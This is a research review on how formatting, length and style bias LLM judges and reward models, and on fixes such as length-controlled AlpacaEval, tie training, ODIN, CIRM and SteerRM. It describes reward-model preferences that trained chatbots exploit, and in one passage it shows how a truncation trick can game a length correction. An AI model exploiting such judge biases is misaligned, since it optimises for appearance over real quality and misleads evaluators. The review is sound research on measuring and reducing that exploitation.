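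Votes alone cannot separate these explanations. Like LMSYS, Zilinskas and colleagues see a need for experiments that change presentation alone.

### Three estimates of what formatting is worth

An invented example shows how far the estimates can differ. Suppose a strong model and a weak model each write 100 answers, and raters score them out of 10. A wrong answer in plain text scores 3. Being correct adds 5 points, and formatting adds 1, half for making the answer easier to use and half for looks alone.

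| | Formatted answers | Share correct | Average score | Plain answers | Share correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80 | 90% | 8.5 | 20 | 70% | 6.5 |
| Weak model | 20 | 50% | 6.5 | 80 | 30% | 4.5 |
| Both | 100 | 82% | 8.1 | 100 | 38% | 4.9 |

A raw comparison puts the value of formatting at 3.2 points (8.1 minus 4.9), which is far too high because the strong model wrote most of the formatted answers.

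A regression that accounts for which model wrote each answer gives an estimate of 2 points, the gap between formatted and unformatted answers from the same model. Arena's style control works similarly. The estimate is still too high because each model's formatted answers are also more often correct. That 20-percentage-point difference in correctness accounts for 1 of the 2 points.

A matched-pair test gives the true effect of 1 point, but it can't show that half of this is useful to readers.

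The choice of method also changes the comparison between the models. The strong model averages 8.1 and the weak one 4.9, a lead of 3.2 points. Of this, 2.6 points come from correct answers, 0.3 from useful formatting and 0.3 from looks. A fair lead would exclude looks and be 2.9 points. The regression reduces the lead to 2.0, which is further from the fair figure than the raw lead was. The regression would remove exactly the right amount if each model formatted its right and wrong answers equally often and formatting were useless to readers.

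### Predicting the verdict at equal length

The best-known correction of this kind for an LLM judge is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced. The correction asks what a model's win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would be if its answers were as long as those of the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. It starts by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

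$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\Big(\frac{\text{length}_m - \text{length}_b}{\text{sd}}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the general strengths of the model and the baseline, $\phi$ is the effect of length, and sd is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term accounts for instruction $x$ being harder for one model than for the other. The function tanh levels off at 1, so extra length has less and less effect.

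The corrected win rate leaves out the length term and averages the remaining prediction over all instructions. Suppose the two models are equally strong, every instruction suits them equally, and $\phi$ is 1. A model whose answers are always one standard deviation longer would win 68% of comparisons, and one whose answers are always two standard deviations longer would win 72%. Both would have a corrected win rate of 50%.

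Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be brief or detailed. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. The correction changed these figures to 51.6% and 41.9%.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This was in early 2024, before Arena had its own style control, so Arena's votes also favoured longer answers. The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had overvalued length even more than the voters did, but it doesn't prove that the correction removed only bias.

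The method treats any advantage a model gains through length as undeserved, so if some answers are longer because they are more complete, the correction removes credit they deserve. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also points out that the estimate requires both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If a model always writes twice as much as the baseline, there are no comparisons at equal length, and the corrected win rate is a guess based on the form of the equation.

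A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut the weaker ones to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised it to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

The results of style control also depend on which features researchers count as style. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes style control as a way to estimate what people would prefer if every model had the same style. *VisionArena* (2024), a study of chats about images, also controls for how specific an answer is, measured by the number of named entities in it. If a user asks about a photograph of a building, the building's name may be the most useful part of the answer, and controlling for named entities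 would then remove substance.

Adding more features also changes the estimates for those already in the regression. The 19% higher odds for bold type in the French votes came from a regression that included other formatting. The figure was 27% when Zilinskas and colleagues tested bold type alone, and 11% when they added length and language. The estimates for headers and lists fell by about 60% when the researchers tested all the formatting features together. Regression is much more reliable for showing that a group of features predicts votes than for estimating how much each feature contributes.

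Researchers can avoid part of this problem by setting the length themselves. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined why training a model's style had changed how often a detector found disclosures in its answers. The training had also changed the length of the answers, so adjusting for length removed part of the effect under study. The researchers instead asked three versions of the model for answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The assigned lengths reproduced most of the gap that style training had produced, though the paper notes that this does not show length was the actual cause.

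### Converting every answer to one format

Another approach is to give every answer the same format before anyone judges it. Removing bold type, for example, prevents it from affecting the verdict. Software can delete asterisks and header symbols without changing the words, which makes this the simplest fix for the preferences that Zhang and colleagues measured.

More complex conversions need a language model, which may change more than the format. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) created matched pairs by telling a model to write an answer in markdown and then remove only the markdown syntax, without paraphrasing. They used automatic pattern matching to confirm that only one version of each answer contained markup. They also read 50 random pairs and found that removing the markup had preserved the information.

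When evaluators remove formatting from answers, they need to check that the content is unchanged. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to remove the markdown from a set of answers without altering their content. Correct coding answers became only 5% shorter on average, from 664 to 628 tokens, but correct safety answers became 55% shorter, from 385 to 172. Deleting symbols alone would be unlikely to halve an answer's length, so some of the plain safety answers probably lost content too.

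Even a perfect conversion leaves differences in length, and it can't repair wording that a model chose to suit a list. If software deletes the hyphens from the bullets about rent subsidies, the "because" is still missing. The evaluator would then be judging a poor paragraph that no user would have received.

Converting responses to plain text also hides good formatting. A table that compares six phones may be much better than six paragraphs, but a judge who sees only plain text can't give credit for that. The method suits questions where layout should make no difference, such as whether a factual answer is right, but not tests of which chatbot people would find most useful.

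### Rewriting an answer twice

Matched pairs can estimate a feature's causal effect better than a regression can, provided that the rewriter changes only that feature. Language models often change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. If the rewritten answer then gets a higher reward, the corrected typos may be the reason.

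Their solution, which Bharadwaj and colleagues also used, is to rewrite the answer a second time and compare the two rewrites, so that both have corrected spelling. They tested this on film reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change whether a review began with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model.

One review that began with a vowel had a reward of −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant had a reward of −5.6, so comparing the two would suggest that the vowel lowered the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero.

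This works if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change and add the same amount to the reward whether or not the answer has the feature. Correcting typing errors probably meets the first condition, but the side effects of changing the formatting may not. A model that turns an argument into bullets may drop the connectives, while one that turns bullets into an argument has to add them. These side effects differ by direction, so they would not cancel out.

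Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers gives. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may be an artifact of such comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues still found that reward models favored added length more than people did. Both results can hold if reward models do have a modest preference for length, which simple comparisons exaggerate because the long and short answers also differ in content.

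Removing a feature can also have a different effect from adding it. Models presumably use lists more often where lists are suitable, so turning those lists into prose could hurt more than turning ordinary prose into lists would help. Studies that only remove formatting may therefore correctly report different results from studies that only add it, even for the same judge.

### Changing one quality changes others

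Asking a model to write in a different style is an even less precise way to change one feature. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 style instructions common in chatbot research, such as "concise", "expert" and "polite". Three models answered opening messages from everyday and task-oriented conversations, with and without each instruction. A judge compared the two answers on all 12 qualities, so a win rate of 50% means the instruction made no difference.

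Asking for concise answers also made them seem less expert and less helpful. They won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. The effects were not always symmetric. Asking for expertise made answers seem more efficient, with a win rate of 66%, but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert, with a win rate of 34.6%.

Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost quality. When they asked Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, its win rate rose from 28% to 71% on expertise but fell from 81% to 48% on conciseness. Altering the model's internal activations to make it more expert similarly reduced its conciseness. Other qualities reinforced each other. For example, asking Qwen3 to be efficient as well as polite raised its win rate on politeness from 70% to 98%.

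The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model that may itself rate longer answers as more expert, so it is unclear from the results whether the concise answers contained less expert knowledge or only looked as if they did. Either way, an ordinary answer and a "concise" one differ in several ways besides length, and a researcher who treated length as the only difference would credit it with the effects of the others.

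### Separate scores for separate qualities

Some evaluators ask for separate scores for correctness and style, and use only the scores they care about. This helps if the judge can assess each quality separately. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Style Outweighs Substance* by asking LLM judges to score answers on five criteria and give an overall preference. They then measured how closely the scores on each criterion tracked the overall score across models, averaging over four judges.

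| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues read this as evidence that judges give style the most weight. But a judge could also form an overall impression first and then choose a style score to match. The high correlation for correctness is similarly ambiguous because an attractive answer might also get a higher correctness score.

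Their next test is more informative because it changed the answers. They took the answers of the model the judge scored highest and introduced one kind of fault at a time. Changing one important fact in every answer, such as by turning "always" into "never", lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

These changes differ in size. Sarcasm affects every sentence, whereas the factual change may affect only one, and a very short answer can lose useful detail. Still, a 13% penalty seems low for getting an important fact wrong. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have missed many of the errors.

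Liu and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Separate scores can't solve the problem if the judge can't tell the right answer from the wrong one, and Nemotron's correctness scores clearly separated good from bad answers only in the safety category, where one answer refused a request and the other complied. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

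### Setting style against correctness

A stronger test starts with answers whose correctness is already known. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, maths and safety. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into good answers, and people confirmed the errors. For code and maths, Liu and colleagues checked the answers with automatic tests and known solutions.

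Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer is written in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "Easy" if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "Normal" if the styles match, and "Hard" if the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A reward model that judged only correctness would do equally well at all three difficulty levels.

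The table gives the share of comparisons in which each of four reward models chose the correct answer. The newest scores come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which reproduces them from the developers' paper.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| The same model with format signals crudely removed | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
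| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first Skywork model had the best average score of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than guessing on Hard comparisons, where the wrong solution is better presented than the right one. In maths, it got only 28.4% of these comparisons right.

The second row shows why a Hard score is misleading on its own. Sun and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations for markdown and plain answers, and subtracted it. Hard accuracy rose to 81.5%, but Easy accuracy fell to 20.8%. The model was still influenced by style. It now favoured plain answers so strongly that it usually rejected correct ones with more formatting, and it became much worse at recognizing the correct answer when both answers had the same style.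 SOLAR also does better on Hard than on Easy comparisons, which points to a milder preference for plain or short answers.

The newest model in the table does well on all three levels, so the weakness that RM-Bench exposed in 2024 was not permanent. But a high score doesn't mean a model has no preference for formatting. A model that uses formatting only to break ties will pass the Hard test but still choose the list whenever two answers are equally correct. The automated search described earlier found a preference for lists on how-to questions in a model from the same Skywork-V2 series. That preference could still affect training when a policy's answers are of similar quality.

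### Scores with no judge involved

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to test the policy instead of the judge. It combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 test items in total, all with known answers. They compared models' scores on it with their scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with GPT-4's answers.

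They started with three versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on a different set of example conversations, then applied DPO with preference data from UltraFeedback. The table shows the scores before and after DPO.

| Example conversations | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
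| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose by half or more in every case, and more than doubled for the Magpie model, but world knowledge fell by one to two points. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error.

Some of the judge's preference may still have been justified, since Magpie's safety score improved by five points. The experiment shows that a judge's score can rise sharply without a similar gain in knowledge, though it used small models and one preference dataset.

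Tests with fixed answers give no credit for presentation that helps readers. To measure that help, evaluators could give people different versions of an answer and check whether they understood it, completed the task or noticed a planted error. In the invented example, such a test could identify the useful half of the formatting point. The formatting would deserve some credit if people who read the formatted version completed more tasks, but not if they only said they preferred it. These tests cost more than votes, and each measures only one kind of benefit.

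### For which tasks are the two inseparable?

Evaluation can separate presentation from substance at least for bold type, where deleting the asterisks gives a clean comparison. Style instructions are less precise. Cho and colleagues found that asking for one quality changed several others. Some people argue that presentation and substance can't be separated at all, since every idea has to take some form, but these results don't establish that.

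The argument is weakest for tasks whose results someone can check. Headers in the explanation don't affect whether a program passes its tests, and the typeface doesn't affect whether a date is correct. Presentation may still affect how easily a person can use the answer, but evaluators can measure that separately.

Presentation is harder to separate from substance in explanations and advice. A longer explanation may include an example that makes the idea clear, or it may repeat the same point. Evaluators can tell the difference by testing readers' understanding, but not by counting words. In the French votes, code blocks went with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests, which suggests that a single correction for code blocks would be wrong for both. These figures depend on the study's unvalidated keyword rules.

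*WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models trained at increasing scale, found a similar division. In subjective tests, the gap between results with and without style control widened as training increased. In other tests, it stayed the same or narrowed. This fits the idea that better preference models can learn to discount length, but are less likely to do so when the criterion is people's taste than when it is more objective.

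When presentation is part of the request, removing its effect from the evaluation would remove some of what the user asked for. Someone who asks for a table or a slide wants a particular layout, and a poem's line breaks are part of the poem. Evaluators can still check whether a table's figures are correct, but they also have to judge its design, and for that they need to know people's preferences.

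## How can training be made less sensitive to presentation?

Developers can train a reward model so that bold type and lists have almost no effect on its scores, without making it much worse at recognizing the better answer. It is less certain that this keeps unnecessary formatting out of a chatbot's answers, because few researchers have trained a chatbot on a corrected reward and then counted the formatting it used.

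### Changing the preference data

The simplest fix is to delete every training pair that contains formatting. Zhang and colleagues tried this for bold type and lists together, which removed 57% of their pairs. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either format, choosing bold type in 49% of matched pairs and lists in 52.5%. But its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 98.3% to 92.2% on ordinary chat questions and from 71.4% to 64.4% on harder ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. Deleting only the pairs with bold type would remove far less data, since bold appears in fewer than 2% of answers, but pairs with lists are too common to delete.

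Another option is to add training pairs that teach the reward model what to ignore. OffsetBias-RM was retrained this way, but the new data did not target formatting. In Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, its win rate for lists rose from 68.5% before the retraining to 84% after it, an increase too large to be due to chance. A developer who tested only for the biases that the new data targeted would have missed this increase.

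*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) starts from the qualities that should matter instead of a list of biases. A language model rewrites an answer to change one of these qualities, and the label records which version is better. Because rewriting can also change the formatting, the method adds pairs labelled as ties. It takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them equally good. These ties would teach a reward model that favours bullet points not to reward them in irrelevant answers, but it could still favour them when both answers are relevant, which is the usual case when training a competent chatbot.

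*DynaCF* (2026) creates its altered answers with fixed rules instead of having a language model rewrite them freely. It also checks that maths and code examples keep key elements such as numbers. This should avoid some side effects of free rewriting, such as GPT-4o correcting typos regardless of what change researchers had asked for.

### Why random labels can remove a preference

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose a more general use of ties. They first explain why collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help. A reward model can learn to favor bold type because chosen answers contain more of it than rejected ones, or because bold type tends to accompany qualities that raters care about, so that some of the reward for those qualities goes to the formatting. Both patterns come from how people write and judge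 answers, so a larger sample from the same source will contain them too.

Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in presentation, and picks the "winner" of each pair at random. Random labels may sound useless, but they have a predictable effect. If the model gives one version a reward $m$ points higher than the other, its average loss over the two possible labels is

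$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This loss is lowest when $m$ is zero, at 0.69, compared with 0.72 for a gap of half a point and 1.13 for a gap of 2 points. Training can lower the loss only by bringing the two rewards closer together. In the simplified model that Moya and colleagues analyse, where a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the ties do not directly change the weights for content, because both answers have the same content.

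Ties weaken a preference without removing it. In the earlier example, raters picked the bold version of a matched pair 62% of the time, which made bold type worth half a point. If developers added one random tie for each of these votes, bold would win about 56% of the combined pairs and be worth a quarter of a point. With three ties per vote, it would win 53% and be worth about an eighth of a point. Moya and colleagues also find that ties work better when the two answers differ more in the unwanted feature.

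Researchers tested tie training on a language model that had to choose between hotels. Only price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size also predicted the better hotel in the training data. With ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on data like the training data. When the researchers reversed the link between the irrelevant details and quality, its accuracy fell to 64%. With tie training, its accuracy was 92% before the reversal and 87% after it.

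The method depends on knowing that two answers are equally good. Commenters on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the paper, agree that ties cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available. If careful raters overlook an error, they may label a correct answer and a flawed one as a tie, which would teach the model to ignore the error. Ties based on careful judgement can still reduce the reward for answers that look good only at first glance.

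Deleting the asterisks from a response with bold type is a fairly easy way to make a pair that should reliably tie, because the wording stays the same. Pairs that differ in length are harder to label as ties, because someone has to decide whether the extra words add anything.

### Choosing the most useful ties

A model learns much more from some ties than from others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that a tie's push is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is again the gap between the two rewards. The value of $\tanh(m/2)$ is 0 when the model is indifferent, 0.24 for a gap of half a point and 0.76 for a gap of 2 points. They therefore train a model on ordinary preferences first, measure its gap on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps.

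One of their tests used emojis, which are close to formatting. Each prompt had two answers, and the safer one was always the right choice. The researchers added different numbers of the same emoji to the two answers, and the safer one usually had more in the training data but fewer in the test. To make ties, they paired the safer answer with a copy without the emojis. A small Llama model trained with 500 of these ties chose the safer answer 68.4% of the time when the ties were those with the largest gaps, and 59.3% when the researchers picked them at random.

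Careful selection helped, but even the better model was wrong nearly a third of the time. DPO needs no separate reward model, so the model tested was itself a policy. Its choice was the answer whose probability training had raised most, so the test does not measure how many emojis the policy would write.

### A reward model with separate outputs for quality and length

A different approach gives the unwanted feature its own place in the reward model. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model to produce two numbers for each answer: $q$ for quality and $\ell$ for length. During training, their sum has to predict the raters' choices:

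$$\text{ranking loss} = -\log \sigma\big((q_{\text{chosen}}+\ell_{\text{chosen}})-(q_{\text{rejected}}+\ell_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and on its own it wouldn't determine which number should contain what. A second loss separates them:

$$\text{correlation penalty} = \big|\rho(q,\text{length})\big| - \rho(\ell,\text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The penalty reaches its minimum of −1 when $q$ is uncorrelated with length and $\ell$ is perfectly correlated with it. A third term encourages the two outputs to use different parts of the model's internal representation. After training, developers discard $\ell$ and use only $q$ as the reward.

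On a set of human preferences, the correction reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the corrected model still got only 45.4% of pairs right when raters had chosen the shorter answer, up from 39.3% before the correction, compared with 82.4% when they had chosen the longer one. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the corrected model chose it about 73% of the time, down from 78%.

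A near-zero correlation can thus hide a strong preference for length. The penalty pools answers to many prompts in one batch, so it may balance out length across prompts while leaving much of the preference that policy training depends on, which is the one between answers to the same prompt.

The researchers trained policies on ODIN's corrected reward using two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. They compared policies whose answers had similar lengths, to reduce the effect of a judge's preference for longer answers. GPT-4 generally preferred the ODIN policies to the others, including those trained with an explicit length penalty, as did eight college students in a smaller test. The study did not count headers, lists or bold type.

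### Extending the method to bold type and lists

Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN by replacing length in the correlation penalty with the number of bold words or list items. Bold type was difficult to handle because it is rare. If 1% of answers contain it, a batch of 16 answers has an 85% chance of containing none, in which case every count is zero and the correlation is undefined. If one answer does contain bold type, the correlation depends almost entirely on that answer's reward, even if that reward had nothing to do with the bold type.

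To fix this, they grouped the training pairs by whether the pairs contained the format, and skipped the penalty for batches without it. The table compares reward models trained with and without this grouping. The last two columns give accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training method | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists | Chat | Harder chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% |
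| Penalty on bold | 56% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% |
| Penalty on bold, reordered | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% |
| Penalty on bold and lists, reordered | 50.5% | 53% | 97.2% | 72.8% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% |

Without reordering, the penalty removed most of the preference for bold type but also lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 14 points. Doubling the penalty lowered the win rate for bold further, to 53.5%, and chat accuracy to 81.5%. Reordering recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. The version that corrected both formats was nearly as neutral as the model trained without formatted pairs, and more accurate.

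The paper appears to misstate which output the researchers kept. It says they evaluated the model using the output trained to follow the formatting count, which corresponds to ODIN's length output. Under the paper's penalty, that output should strongly favour bold type, so a win rate near 50% would be hard to explain. The results make sense if the researchers kept the quality output, as ODIN does.

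Zhang and colleagues used this corrected reward to re-rank eight existing chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first, and Llama 3 70B fell three to fifth. The researchers did not train a policy on the reward, so these changes don't show how such a policy would behave.

### Separating relevant from irrelevant features automatically

Correcting for a specific feature, such as bold type, doesn't address biases that nobody has noticed. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which is meant to avoid this limitation. It divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which the reward can use, and a "non-causal" part, which it can't. A second predictor uses the non-causal part to predict the raters' choices, and training adjusts that part to make the predictions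 fail. The training objective also limits how much information the causal part can carry.

This method may not exclude formatting. If raters choose bold answers more often, bold type helps to predict their choices. The method has no independent evidence about why raters chose an answer, and its training pushes useful predictors out of the non-causal part, so it could easily classify bold type as causal.

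Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers but only 20% of rejected ones, which made it a strong but meaningless clue. They then tested the reward models on data where the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with models trained on unaltered data, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. This result is encouraging because the limit on information may have made CausalRM less likely to use the phrase, though the test doesn't establish that CausalRM would also be less likely to use lists or bold type as clues.

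Yang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using either CausalRM or an ordinary reward model. In conversations resembling the training data, an LLM judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 55% of comparisons and the other policy in 12%, with the rest tied. They did not report how much formatting the policies used.

Their results also illustrate why researchers need to train policies instead of relying on tests of reward models. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information a reward model can use, was nearly as accurate as the ordinary reward model on maths preferences (66.1% against 67.9%). But training with InfoRM reduced the share of maths problems the policy solved from 66.9% to 48.0%, while the policy trained with the ordinary reward model solved 67.8%.

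### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining is expensive, so some methods correct the reward afterwards. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each character, usually 0.001 points, so an answer loses one point for every extra 1,000 characters. A more flexible method fits a curve to reward against length, then subtracts the part of each reward that length predicts. Like AlpacaEval's length correction, this can remove credit that longer answers deserve.

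*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* compares these two methods with its own, CIRM. CIRM finds neurons (units inside the reward model) whose activity tracks one of five features: length, paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks or bold type. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM sets these neurons to their median values, so they can't contribute to a difference between two answers' scores. This changes fewer than 2% of the neurons.

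The researchers applied all three methods to two reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM. On RM-Bench, fitting a length curve raised FsfairX's accuracy on Hard comparisons from 50% to 80%, but lowered it on Easy ones from 88% to 60%. The correction replaced a preference for elaborate answers with one for plain answers. CIRM avoided this overcorrection largely because it had little effect, changing both of FsfairX's scores by less than one point.

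They then used the corrected rewards to label preference pairs and trained chatbots on them with DPO. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model from Google. Each bold phrase uses two pairs of asterisks. The win rates come from AlpacaEval's length-controlled comparison, and the other figures come from answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Reward used in training | Length compared with starting model | Pairs of asterisks per answer | Exclamation marks per answer | Length-controlled win rate |
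|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 14.8 | 0.42 | 48.4% |
| GRM | +16% | 21.2 | 0.50 | 58.8% |
| GRM, length penalty | −10% | 18.3 | 0.66 | 61.5% |
| GRM, length curve | +9% | 20.0 | 0.62 | 59.9% |
| GRM, CIRM | +14% | 20.1 | 0.49 | 59.2% |
| FsfairX | +22% | 18.6 | 0.24 | 55.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | +2% | 15.3 | 0.24 | 61.0% |
| FsfairX, length curve | −3% | 14.2 | 0.20 | 60.6% |
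| FsfairX, CIRM | +22% | 18.4 | 0.25 | 57.8% |

CIRM targets bold type directly but barely reduced it. The length penalty reduced it more with both reward models, presumably because shorter answers have less room for bold phrases. The CIRM paper calls the length corrections flawed because they often lowered ordinary win rates and MT-Bench scores. But ordinary win rates favour longer answers, so shorter answers can be expected to lose some comparisons. On the length-controlled measure, the length penalty beat CIRM with both reward models, for both Gemma and a Llama chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo judged those comparisons, and none of the scores corrects for its bias toward bold type.

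Sun and colleagues' method, SteerRM, changes the reward model's internal activity more selectively. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognizable meaning. For example, one responds to the asterisks that mark bold type. Using 500 matched pairs, Sun and colleagues find the ten features that respond most consistently to markdown. They set these to zero whenever the model scores an answer, then convert the remaining features back into the model's activity.

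SteerRM works much better than subtracting the average difference between markdown and plain answers, which made a Skywork model reject most correct answers that had elaborate formatting. With SteerRM, the same model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 56.5% on Hard comparisons and fell from 88.9% to 83.9% on Easy ones, narrowing the gap between them by about a third. When the two answers had the same style, accuracy fell by less than one point. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to length, which also varies between the styles in RM-Bench and which SteerRM does not target.

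On average across six reward models, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1. The ten features do not transfer safely between models. When Sun and colleagues applied the features they found in the Skywork model to a related one, Tulu, its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and its accuracy on answers of the same style fell by ten points. So developers would need to repeat the search for each reward model. The main experiments did not include training a policy with SteerRM.

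### Charging rubrics for unneeded content

These corrections don't directly address rubric-based training, where an answer can earn credit for every item it mentions and lose nothing for padding. A rubric could also measure precision, the share of an answer's content that the question calls for. If an answer scored 0.8 for coverage but half of its content was unnecessary, multiplying coverage by precision would reduce its reward to 0.4. The same answer without the unnecessary content would keep the full 0.8.

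It is difficult to decide what counts as unnecessary. A warning that the user didn't ask for might be the most important sentence in a medical answer, and a judge could wrongly penalize it because no item in the rubric mentions it. A policy could also learn to leave out anything the judge might question. The penalty would have to be small enough not to discourage useful additions.

### How the fixes compare

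The table compares the methods on how much they need to know in advance and how thoroughly researchers have tested them in policy training.

| Method | Must developers name the feature? | Policy trained? | Features counted in the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting formatted pairs | Yes | Yes | Bold type and lists |
| Tie training | Not in principle | Yes | None |
| ODIN | Yes | Yes | Length |
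| ODIN adapted to bold and lists | Yes | No | – |
| CausalRM | No | Yes | None |
| Length penalty and length curve | Yes | Yes | Length, bold type and exclamation marks, among others |
| CIRM | Yes | Yes | Length, bold type and exclamation marks, among others |
| SteerRM | Yes | No | – |

Tie training, which assigns random labels to pairs of equally good answers, does not require a list of biases because it reduces the reward for any irrelevant feature that differs between the two answers. However, the experiments used ties built around known features. A tie can't correct the reward for a feature that is the same in both answers, so a developer still needs pairs that differ in the relevant biases.

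Automatic searches can help by first finding candidate biases. The search that found Skywork-V2's preference for triple spaces could supply features for new ties or for a two-output reward model. Another approach estimates how each training example affects an unwanted preference. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet use such estimates, called susceptibilities, to reweight preference pairs. With either approach, someone still has to decide whether a preference is a mistake.

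That decision matters most where formatting is useful. A reward model trained on ties between lists and plain text might learn to give no credit for numbered steps in the radiator instructions. None of the studies tested this directly. Zhang and colleagues removed from RewardBench the pairs in which only one answer had the format in question, so their high accuracy scores don't cover cases where formatting should help. RM-Bench's Easy comparisons come closer to a test because the correct answer is also the more elaborate one, but the elaborate style isn't what makes it correct. SteerRM lost 5.1 points on these comparisons. It may have removed only a shortcut, as Sun and colleagues believe, or it may also have removed some legitimate credit for clarity.

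A developer could reduce this risk by using ties only where layout makes no difference, such as in one-word classifications, and not for how-to questions. A blanket correction is risky because it can push reward models away from a preference they share with people, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction for lists did.

Removing one feature from a reward can also shift optimization pressure to others. With GRM, the chatbot used more exclamation marks under both length corrections than under the uncorrected reward. The numbers are small, and the effect did not appear with FsfairX, so it may depend on the reward model. OffsetBias-RM's stronger preference for lists is clearer evidence that correcting some biases can worsen another, though that change occurred in the reward model itself.

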